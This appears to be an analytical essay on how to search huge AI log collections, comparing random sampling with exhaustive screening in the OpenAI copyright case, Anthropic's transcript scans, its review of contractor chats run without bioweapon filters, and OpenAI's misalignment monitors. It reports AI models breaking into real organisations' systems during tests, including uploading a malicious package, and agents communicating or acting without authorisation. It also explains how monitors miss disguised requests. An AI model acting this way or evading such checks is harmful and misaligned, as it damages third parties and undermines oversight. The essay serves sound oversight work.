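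Those small percentages can still represent many articles. The Times alone is suing over about 6 million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, and 2.6% of 6 million is more than 150,000. These experiments measure what a determined expert can extract, which may be very different from what users received, so the logs are better evidence about users.

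### Chats that had no chance of selection

The sampling frame was the consumer chats that OpenAI had kept from those two years. It contains nothing from after November 2024, so it provides no direct evidence about later models or habits. It also excludes business accounts, whose logs OpenAI says it does not control. Use through the API, the interface that lets other companies build ChatGPT's models into their own products, is excluded too. If a company used the API to republish articles, the sample would not show it. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs.

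Deleted chats are a more serious gap, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have been more likely to delete the conversation or use the "Temporary Chat" setting. The publishers raised the deletions with Wang in January 2025, and on 13 May Wang's *Order* required OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output logs it would otherwise delete.

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of chats during the lawsuit, some after Wang's order. They say it deleted over a million of the conversations they had picked for the sample, lost another 731,402 to a processing error, and substituted others. Together, these conversations make up close to a tenth of the sample.

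A gap of that size could bias the result, but probably not by enough to save the publishers' case on verbatim copying. If ChatGPT had regurgitated articles ten times as often in the missing tenth as in the rest, the expert would have found about 46 instances instead of 24, or one in 430,000 conversations. The chats that users deleted before anyone picked the sample could matter more, since they may be a much larger share of the total.

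One way to find out is to compare deleted chats with retained ones while some of the deleted ones still exist. A protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, apparently designed for this, called for a test sample and a control sample of 5 million rows each. OpenAI was to search the users' prompts for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall". The publishers' motion mentions court-ordered sampling of the deletions, but the results are redacted in the public version.

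The publishers also say that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. Such a shortage could affect the part of the case where OpenAI's legal position may be weakest. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which backed neither side, told the court that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not.

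The publishers want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample while letting them use it to show how ChatGPT handles their articles. There is some logic to this seemingly one-sided request, because a single example proves that something happened even if the sample is skewed, while a claim that it almost never happens requires a representative sample. The motion was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026. Stein had also not ruled on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, although he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

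### Privacy favours a smaller sample, rarity a larger one

Each conversation added to a sample exposes another private exchange to lawyers and experts, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly because halving the margin of error requires four times as many conversations. At the publishers' lower estimate, going from 20 million to 80 million chats would narrow the margin from 14% to 7% and expose another 60 million chats. If the dispute is about whether regurgitation is rare, the added precision wouldn't justify that exposure, because the answer would hardly change.

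The case for a larger sample is stronger when the output in question is rarer. If an output appeared in 1,000 of 20 billion conversations, a sample of 20 million would include about one of them, and a sample of 120 million about six. If a single exchange were decisive, no compromise on sample size would be acceptable, because a 95% chance of including that exchange would require handing over 19 billion conversations.

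A search of every log would serve both purposes better, because software could scan the conversations and people would see only the matches. The publishers asked for something close to this early in the case. OpenAI keeps logs in a searchable form for 30 days before compressing or deleting them, and the publishers wanted it to search each month's logs for their articles within that time. OpenAI said it had no suitable tool and that building one would be very costly.

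The publishers now say this was false. They allege that a project called Giraffe had given OpenAI tools for finding copied text, and that by June 2023 the company had 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI dismissed these as unrepresentative. That is a good reason not to estimate a rate from them, even though there are nearly four times as many as in the agreed sample. They could still supply examples, however. The publishers also say that soon after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the outputs quoted in the complaint. Searching for known wording is a much better way to find one exchange than drawing conversations at random.

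A full search would still miss outputs that its matching rules did not cover, such as close paraphrases. To check for those, the publishers would need an elusion test, which would again expose mostly other people's private chats.

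## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for four break-ins

A company can search all of its own test records because doing so exposes far fewer private conversations than OpenAI would expose by opening up ChatGPT's logs. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scanned about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's computers during a test. It found four, all of which it already knew about.

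### The July review of 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. An evaluation run is a single session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment while the company logs its actions (Fortune, 2026).

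By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents. In each, Claude was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional company's machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open, and Claude entered the systems of real organisations.

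Claude did not have to break out of anything to get there. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. Because the connection was open, a search for escape attempts could have missed all three incidents.

The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 runs instead of reviewing all of them, its chance of including at least one of the six would have been

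1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 4%

Anthropic would have had to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000, for a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. Even a lucky sample would probably have contained only one of the four similar runs and missed the other two incidents. For a 95% chance of finding all three incidents, Anthropic would have had to read 97% of the runs.

This arithmetic holds only if someone reads each sampled transcript to the end, which is hard when the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In one of the four similar runs, Claude spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended, fictional target and found the real company only in the last eighth of the transcript. A reader who skimmed only the beginning would have seen an ordinary exercise.

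### The transcripts that the July review left out

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an "agentic search", in which an AI model decides where to look. In August, Anthropic began collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. On 9 September it announced that these contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's machine in January 2026.

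Anthropic's own account suggests that the transcript of the fourth incident was never among the 141,006 covered by the agentic search. If so, it was outside the sampling frame, and even a perfect reader of all 141,006 would have missed the incident. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported that the search had scanned the 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case, which makes it sound as though the search had looked at the right transcript and failed to recognise the problem.

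Such a gap was likely because Anthropic defined that frame as the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The incidents happened because Anthropic was wrong about which runs had internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. A list based on how the tests were meant to work would have left out runs that had access unintentionally.

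A better lead was that all of the July incidents came from Irregular's exercises. Anthropic could have listed every run of those exercises and compared the list with the 141,006 it had reviewed. The fourth incident turned out to come from the same partner's environment. Comparing the witnesses with the computers searched would similarly have exposed the uncollected files in *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*. Anthropic made its comparison more or less by accident, when it put together a second collection for METR and noticed transcripts that were missing from the first.

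### How the two-stage scan worked

Anthropic then cast what it called "an intentionally wide net". The 481 million transcripts included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, as well as transcripts from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. They also included sessions from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards, and logs from subagents, models that do part of a task for another model.

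The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. An IP address identifies a machine on a network, and some ranges are reserved for private networks. A public address in the transcript of a supposedly sealed test is therefore a reason to look closer, though it may be harmless. This stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total.

In the second stage, Claude reviewed all 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

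Anthropic had found all four incidents before it started the larger scan of 481 million transcripts, which added evidence that there were no others. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gets the order wrong.

The four incidents involved seven runs in total. The table shows that a random sample would have helped little at any point in the search.

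| Transcripts | Break-in runs | Chance that 1,000 random transcripts include at least one | Share to read for a 95% chance of at least one | Share to read for a 95% chance of every incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 in the July review | 6 | 4% | 39% | 97% |
| 481 million in the wide scan | 7 | 1 in 69,000 | 35% | 98% |
| 9.2 million flagged by the first stage | 7 | 1 in 1,300 | 35% | 98% |

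A 35% sample of the full 481 million transcripts is about 167 million. The first stage removed 98% of the transcripts, but sampling the rest would still have been impractical, because 35% of the flagged transcripts is 3.2 million. The required share stayed at 35% because it depends on the number of break-in runs, which the first stage did not change.

A screen succeeds because it examines every record, at least briefly. A random sample finds a particular break-in with probability f × r, where f is the fraction of transcripts sampled and r is the chance that a reader recognises the break-in. A two-stage screen replaces f with s, the chance that the first stage flags it:

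chance that a two-stage screen finds it = s × r

For a sample of 3,000 from 481 million transcripts, f is about 1 in 160,000 and shrinks as the collection grows, while s does not depend on the collection's size. If the first stage flags 95% of break-ins and the reader recognises 90% of those, the screen has about an 86% chance of finding any particular break-in. These percentages are invented, but even a mediocre screen would be thousands of times more likely than the sample to find a given break-in.

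The first stage can be imprecise as long as it rarely misses a real case. Only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts it flagged came from a break-in. Having people read them all would be impractical, since one person would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years, at an assumed one minute per transcript. Claude could read them instead, so Anthropic could accept millions of false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

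Anthropic also had an easier target than most lawyers do. Internet access tends to leave traces a program can recognise without understanding the rest of the transcript. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had no such trace to search for in documents that avoided the word "accident".

### How far to trust the finding of no further incidents

The scan's negative result has no confidence level because Anthropic did not draw a random sample. The first stage did not flag about 472 million transcripts, so Claude never reviewed them in the second. Any break-in without the signs that Anthropic looked for would still be among them.

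An ordinary elusion test would not settle whether the screen missed any break-ins. Suppose Claude read another 9.2 million transcripts, drawn at random from that pile, and found no break-ins. This would double the second stage's work, but the upper bound from finding none would still allow about 150 missed transcripts, compared with the seven that Anthropic knows about. Testing the screen on known examples is one better way to measure its false negatives.

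Anthropic already knew of four incidents, and the scan found all four again, which is some evidence that it worked. Ecologists' method of catching, marking and recapturing animals gives an idea of how strong that evidence is. If there were really six incidents, and the earlier searches and the wide scan had each found four at random, they would have found the same four only one time in 15. With seven incidents, it would have been one time in 35. The match would therefore make three or more missed incidents unlikely if the two rounds of searching had been independent.

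But the two rounds were not independent. Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the wide scan, and both rounds searched transcripts for internet access. All four incidents also came from exercises built by the same partner, so they show little about how well the scan would find a different sort of break-in. Both rounds could have missed the same unusual case, and the overlap between their results would not reveal it.

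The result also depends on Claude's judgement as a reader, and some of the evidence was easy to misread. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). It based this partly on Claude's repeated statements that the systems it was attacking were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its staff had reached the July conclusion about runs they already knew to be break-ins. Anthropic also found that a model's stated reasoning can mislead an AI reader, which is a serious concern when the AI reader has to decide which of 9.2 million transcripts deserve attention.

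Adding human readers does not necessarily solve this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different screening system, which checks the environments used to train models. Automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The phrase "similar or worse severity" also doesn't rule out milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal tests, Anthropic found several faults in its isolated environments that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside. Someone had to decide what separated those cases from a reportable incident. A critic who cared about every time a model went beyond its permitted environment would want a different count.

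Finally, the frame was wide but incomplete. It covered "many" of the tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so it presumably left some out. It also seems to have excluded at least one serious incident that was already public. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, for which it had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic treated this incident separately from the four. If the scan had included those transcripts, it should have found a fifth serious case.

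Random sampling would have worked well on AISI's tests because the behaviour was common in a small set of records. Anyone with access to the 43 runs could have read 11 at random and had a 95% chance of including at least one of the nine that showed the behaviour.

### Months without anyone noticing

The earliest of the incidents disclosed in July dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic found the first three within a day of starting to look, so the delay came from not searching sooner.

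Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. It does not give the size of the sample. If the reviews had covered a random 10% of runs, the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been 52%, but the chance of including any particular one would have been only 10%. The software could also have failed to flag a run that it reviewed.

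The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in the July incidents, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic defences removed it in less than an hour, after 15 systems had installed it, but apparently nobody traced it to an Anthropic test.

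Evidence from outside a company sometimes reveals what its AI agents have done. Muncaster reports that researchers calling themselves the Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the site to share answers during a research task. The researchers used a public website and had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident. But this method only works for behaviour that leaves visible traces where outsiders happen to look.

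Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about the incidents on 10 August and received a reply two weeks later, which he called insufficient. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether it could now confirm "that these three incidents are the only ones". Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later.

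Casar was right to ask about coverage, because the missing incident was outside the records Anthropic had reviewed. Anthropic identified the missing transcripts at some point in August, possibly after it had replied to him. If Anthropic had described the records it reviewed more fully in July, outsiders might at least have been able to ask about particular kinds of test that were missing from them.

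He also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This seems fair for the systems Anthropic had at the time. The company started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure and because of it, though it calls its review proactive and did find the incidents before any victim complained. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the April incident could easily have gone unnoticed for much longer.

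Casar also asked whether anyone had kept and reviewed network logs, which record a machine's connections to other machines. These logs would have been especially useful here because, in a test that permits no internet access, any connection to an outside machine is a warning, whatever the model believed or wrote about it. Searching them could also have identified runs with internet access without relying on anyone's beliefs about how the tests were set up. Anthropic had already conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

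Someone still has to recognise that such evidence is important. Casar points out that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May. Nobody escalated it. A larger sample would not have helped, because the team had already seen the behaviour.

Anthropic has since built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect when a model tries to escape from a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a much better response than reviewing a larger sample afterwards, because it covers every action in the tests where it runs and can prevent harm as well as find it. Its value depends on what share of real cases it detects and whether it runs in every test that needs it.

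The Next Web observes that duties to report serious AI incidents, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that never searches its transcripts may therefore have nothing to report. Anthropic's disclosure brought it bad publicity and letters from Congress, which a less careful company could have avoided by not searching. Requiring companies to search, and to say what they searched, would remove some of the incentive not to.

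### METR's investigation

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 9 September, gives an outside organisation a chance to check the search. Anthropic says METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement covers all four incidents and initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

With access to only the four known incidents, METR could judge how the models behaved and whether Anthropic had described the incidents accurately. To judge whether there were other incidents, it needs to examine how Anthropic chose the 481 million transcripts and look at those that the first stage passed over. It could then search the transcripts itself for different signs, as the publishers suing OpenAI can do with their 20 million conversations. Network logs would also help, if Anthropic and Irregular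 kept them.

METR had apparently not published any findings from this investigation by early December 2026, about a month after the initial eight weeks would have ended. It has published two reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in the meantime, but neither is an independent check of the transcript search. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's August report on the risks of its models, but relied solely on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but was about how far AI is speeding up AI research.

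METR's access has grown since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but said in July that it could not yet release the others because it had to protect the organisations affected. The unreleased transcripts would help outsiders judge the known break-ins, but to look for a fifth they would need access to the hundreds of millions of transcripts in which Anthropic reported finding nothing comparable.

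## Anthropic's check of 133 million exchanges that ran without bioweapon filters

For eleven months, the filters that stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic screened for misuse by these contractors and found no clear cases, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely the screen was to miss misuse. Anthropic had no known cases to test the screen against. When it scanned its test transcripts for break-ins the same year, it could check whether the scan found the four incidents it already knew about.

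### Eleven months without filters or logs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on the platforms where outside workers talk to its models and rate the answers, which helps to train later models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on any of this traffic between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with such filters, and April 2026. The workers had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

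The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off logging as well as blocking. Nobody could look up which conversations the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had to go back to the transcripts. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a review of the transcripts Anthropic had retained. Any it had not kept would be outside the sampling frame.

The vendors that employed the workers also vetted them. Anthropic writes that many of these vendors could not have stopped even fairly unsophisticated attackers, and that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. One such job was red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful answers out of a model so that the company can fix the problem.

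Sending a harmless message, written to trigger the filters, through each platform every day and checking that it was blocked would have exposed the gap almost immediately. Red-teamers were already sending messages that the filters should have caught, so the absence of any flags from 50,000 people was a warning sign.

### The 1,197 flagged transcripts

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the workers sent during those months and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic teams using the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

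Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company reasons that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks.

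Short conversations are weak evidence that nobody got repeated help. The workers averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so a worker could have pursued a single project over many brief conversations. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that sustained use is more dangerous but argues that one conversation could be enough for someone stuck on a particular problem.

The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention than they got. Anthropic had named red-teaming as a likely way in for an attacker, and the job would have been excellent cover because it involved asking for dangerous information. If the 30 transcripts reviewed came from the 378 that the screen flagged, about 34 of the 378 could still have been bad even though none of the 30 were. Staff could have read the other 348 in a few days. They might not have been able to tell from the text whether someone was a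 genuine tester or an attacker working as one, so they would also have needed to check what each person had been assigned to do.

Anthropic was less reassuring about its safeguards in general, writing that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had overlooked these platforms. In an earlier failure on the platforms, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

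### Reading a sample of what the screen passed over

An exchange is "bad" here if a worker was really seeking help with a biological weapon. The most obvious way to look for bad exchanges that Sonnet 5 missed is to read a random sample of the exchanges it did not flag.

If staff read 3,000 exchanges and find no bad ones, the zero-finding bound is 1 in 1,000, which still allows for about 133,000 bad exchanges in the full set. Staff would have to read about 400,000 exchanges to lower that number to 1,000, and about 34 million to lower it to ten. If there were ten bad exchanges, a sample of 3,000 would have about one chance in 4,400 of including any of them.

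Lawyers judge such a figure against the number of relevant documents they found, but Anthropic had found no clear misuse to compare it with.

A weighted sample uses the same reading time better. If the screen gives every exchange a risk score, staff can read a large share of those that narrowly escaped a flag and a small share of the rest. They must then correct for the unequal chances, as the AutoStop stopping rule does, by counting a bad exchange that had probability π of selection as 1/π:

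estimated number of bad exchanges missed = sum of 1/π over the bad exchanges in the sample

This is right on average because each bad exchange enters the sample with probability π and counts as 1/π when sampled, so it adds π × 1/π = 1 to the average estimate. The table shows an invented case with 100 missed exchanges, most scoring just below the threshold.

| Risk score | Exchanges | Number read | Each bad one found counts as | Bad exchanges present | Expected in the sample |
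|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| Middling | 990,000 | 500 | 1,980 | 15 | 0.008 |
| Low | 132 million | 500 | 264,000 | 5 | 0.00002 |

The weighted sample would find about 16 bad exchanges, whereas a plain sample of 3,000 would almost certainly find none. The usual estimate would be about 80, a little below the true number. About one time in 130, the sample would include a middling exchange, which would push the estimate to around 2,000. Those rare overestimates raise the average estimate to 100.

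The weighted sample offers less protection if the screen is badly wrong. Staff read only 500 exchanges from the low-scoring group, so if they find no bad exchanges, the upper bound for that group alone is about 790,000, six times the bound from the plain sample. Weighting therefore makes sense only if the scores are informative.

Anthropic samples unevenly when it monitors its own staff's use of Claude. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor covers 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else. To estimate the total number of problems, each one found would count as 4, 500 or 5,000, respectively. The last figure is unreliable because coverage at the 0.02% rate is inconsistent, and this weighting requires knowing each record's chance of selection.

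Weighting cannot correct for records that had no chance of being selected. thezvi criticises Anthropic for leaving out steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that they can do no harm, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review.

### Planting test items

Testers can avoid the problem of rarity by adding known bad exchanges to the records, running the screen, and counting how many of them it flags. The share it flags is an estimate of r, the probability that the screen catches a bad exchange.

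If the screen catches all 100 planted examples, the zero-finding bound applies to its misses, so r is at least about 97%. If it catches 90, the 95% range for r is roughly 82% to 95%. Preparing 100 good examples takes far less work than reading hundreds of thousands of random exchanges.

Realistic examples are hard to write. A tester who helped design the screen will tend to write the kind of request it was designed to catch, so someone else should write the examples. If people review the flagged transcripts, they should also receive some planted examples without being told, to measure how often they dismiss a real problem.

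Anthropic's red-teaming exercises could serve as a test set, since participants deliberately asked for harmful content. The screen flagged 378 of their transcripts. If assignment records showed that 420 should have been flagged, r would be about 90% for that kind of request. The calculation would take little work, but red-teamers may write more openly than someone with a real plan.

Tests like these can reveal serious losses. When Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude, a second stage removes false alarms before people review the rest. thezvi reports that in Anthropic's evaluations this stage cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. Without the tests, reviewers would have seen a shorter list but not that true positives were missing from it.

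The 133-million-exchange review also produced a short list. Sonnet 5 flagged one transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, while the first stage of the break-in search flagged 1.9% of all transcripts. Biological requests are rarer than web addresses, so the rate should be lower. But only 62 transcripts were left to read after sorting, so Anthropic could easily have lowered the threshold and handled many more false alarms.

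### Running a second screen

A second screen can estimate the first one's misses without planted examples. Suppose screen A finds a bad exchanges, screen B finds b, and m of them are on both lists. If the two work independently, the share of B's finds that A also caught is a fair estimate of A's recall:

recall of A ≈ m / b

number missed by both ≈ (a − m) × (b − m) / m

If screen A finds 40 items, screen B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, then A found 24 of B's 30, which puts its recall at about 80%. Together the screens have found 46 items, and about four more remain. Ecologists use the same method when they mark and recapture animals to estimate a population.

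For the second screen, Anthropic could run the old transcripts through the filters that should have been on, which would also show what they would have blocked. But the same company designed both screens with similar ideas of what a harmful request looks like, so they would probably miss some of the same exchanges. In that case, the overlap between what the two screens caught would be too large, and the estimate of what remained undetected would be too small.

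A screen that uses a different kind of evidence is more independent. OpenAI describes one on its alignment blog, in which a model checks users' reactions for signs that an answer failed them, even if they did not realise it. This screen suits failures that leave users worse off, but it would be poor at finding misuse, because someone who got the dangerous help they wanted would have no complaint.

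Anthropic could get better independent evidence about the contractors by checking which of them kept returning to biology when their assigned work had nothing to do with it, regardless of the words they used.

### What a clean result is worth

A screen that reads everything and finds nothing can be much stronger evidence than an empty random sample. Suppose there are x bad exchanges and the whole process, including the people who read the flagged transcripts, catches each with probability r. If its successes and failures are independent, then

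chance of missing all x = (1 − r)^x

The last column of this table gives the smallest number of bad exchanges that a clean result would rule out with 95% confidence.

| Chance of catching each one (r) | Chance of missing a single one | Chance of missing all of five | Number ruled out by a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 in 900 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 in 10 | 59% | 29 |
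| 1% | 99 in 100 | 95% | 299 |

Because a screen checks every exchange, even one that catches only 1% of bad exchanges would, if it found none, rule out there being 299 or more. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 would rule out only 133,000 or more. But a single bad exchange could be the critical item, and a screen that catches 90% of bad exchanges would still miss it one time in ten.

There may have been harmful exchanges to find. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked bad actors' attempts to use its models for, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. Those people may not resemble contractors hired to rate answers, but their attempts show that some users do seek this kind of help.

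### When one disguise hides every request

The formula treats each bad exchange as an independent chance to catch somebody. That is badly wrong if one person makes all the requests and disguises them the same way, because a screen that misses the first will probably miss the others.

If a screen catches 80% of planted examples and its misses are independent, it will miss all of ten bad exchanges about one time in 10 million. Now suppose it always catches four-fifths of the ways people phrase such requests and never catches the rest. It will still catch 80% of the planted examples if the testers use the same mix of phrasings, but a person who sticks to one phrasing has a one in five chance of getting every request past it, whether they make ten or a thousand.

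Most real screens will fall somewhere between these extremes. If R is the chance of catching a request from a particular person, and R varies from person to person, then

chance of missing all x requests from one person = average of (1 − R)^x

This average is always at least as high as the figure the simple formula gives for the average R, and it can be far higher. Extra requests from the same person may therefore add little reassurance. It is safer to count people or different disguises, and to count a group who learned the same disguise from each other only once.

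Correlated misses also undermine most ways of measuring false negatives. Planted examples reveal a disguise only if a tester thinks of it, so testers should use many styles and report the worst result as well as the average. In a weighted sample, disguised requests may get low scores and end up in the group that staff read least. Two screens that miss the same disguised requests will agree closely, so comparing them makes both look more accurate than they are. A plain random sample doesn't depend on the screen's scores, but it is far too small to find a few people, and the disguise may also fool its readers.

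thezvi makes the same distinction about the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring. Losing true positives at random is tolerable if enough remain to reveal a problem, but losing them in a predictable pattern is much more dangerous, particularly if someone can learn the pattern.

Sampling people instead of exchanges would help. If Anthropic picked 3,000 of the 50,000 workers at random, had a model examine everything each of them wrote, and found no misuse, the upper bound would be about 50 misusers among all the workers. The model would have to read roughly 8 million exchanges, which is feasible, and it could catch a project spread over many innocent-looking conversations. Anthropic uses a similar argument to justify keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is, the company says it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests over time, which a screen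 that judges messages one by one cannot do.

### How OpenAI checks its own monitors

In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended, real-world traffic. To do so, it would need more red-teaming and more targeted control evaluations, which are experiments that test whether a monitor catches deliberate misbehaviour.

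The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents, but coverage doesn't measure how many problems it recognises. Employees' reports provide a useful second screen, since the monitor flagged everything they had reported independently, along with cases they had not reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, because catching ten out of ten would show only that r was at least 74%. Employees also tend to report behaviour that is obvious or causes trouble, which should be easiest for a monitor to catch.

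OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company had by October. The layers are probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If each automated layer sees only what the previous one passed on, each can add its own misses to the earlier ones, so testing the complete system is more informative than testing its parts separately.

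OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming. Recorded incidents are real but include only what somebody noticed. Simulated attacks are planted examples and cover only what the testers think of. An audit of current traffic can turn up a failure that nobody thought to simulate, but a random audit, like any random sample, can easily miss rare failures unless it is large.

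OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, sets out what fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing can each reveal and where each falls short. Outsiders could work out much of what limits an audit of traffic the monitor did not flag if OpenAI reported how many records its auditors read, how they chose them, and how many planted problems they recognised.

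## ChatGPT: estimating how common crisis conversations are, and finding the dangerous ones

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A company can make this kind of estimate with an imperfect screen, because it can correct for the screen's errors if it knows roughly how common they are. Finding the one user who is about to hurt somebody is much harder, because the company has to be right about a particular person and may have to decide whether to call the police.

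### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of sensitive conversation. The company wrote detailed guides describing each kind and asked outside experts to review its definitions. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society used to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

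| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign. The columns also differ slightly for suicide, where the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

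OpenAI described these estimates as initial and warned that they might change materially. They count signs in text, which are not diagnoses. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people would include many in crisis.

Outsiders cannot check the figures. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, found that even members of OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing did not know how the company had calculated its figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI had not disclosed how it defines or detects delusions associated with AI.

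OpenAI has since reported that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These percentages measure the quality of the answers, so they do not update the estimates of how many people are in crisis.

### How a few false positives change a rate

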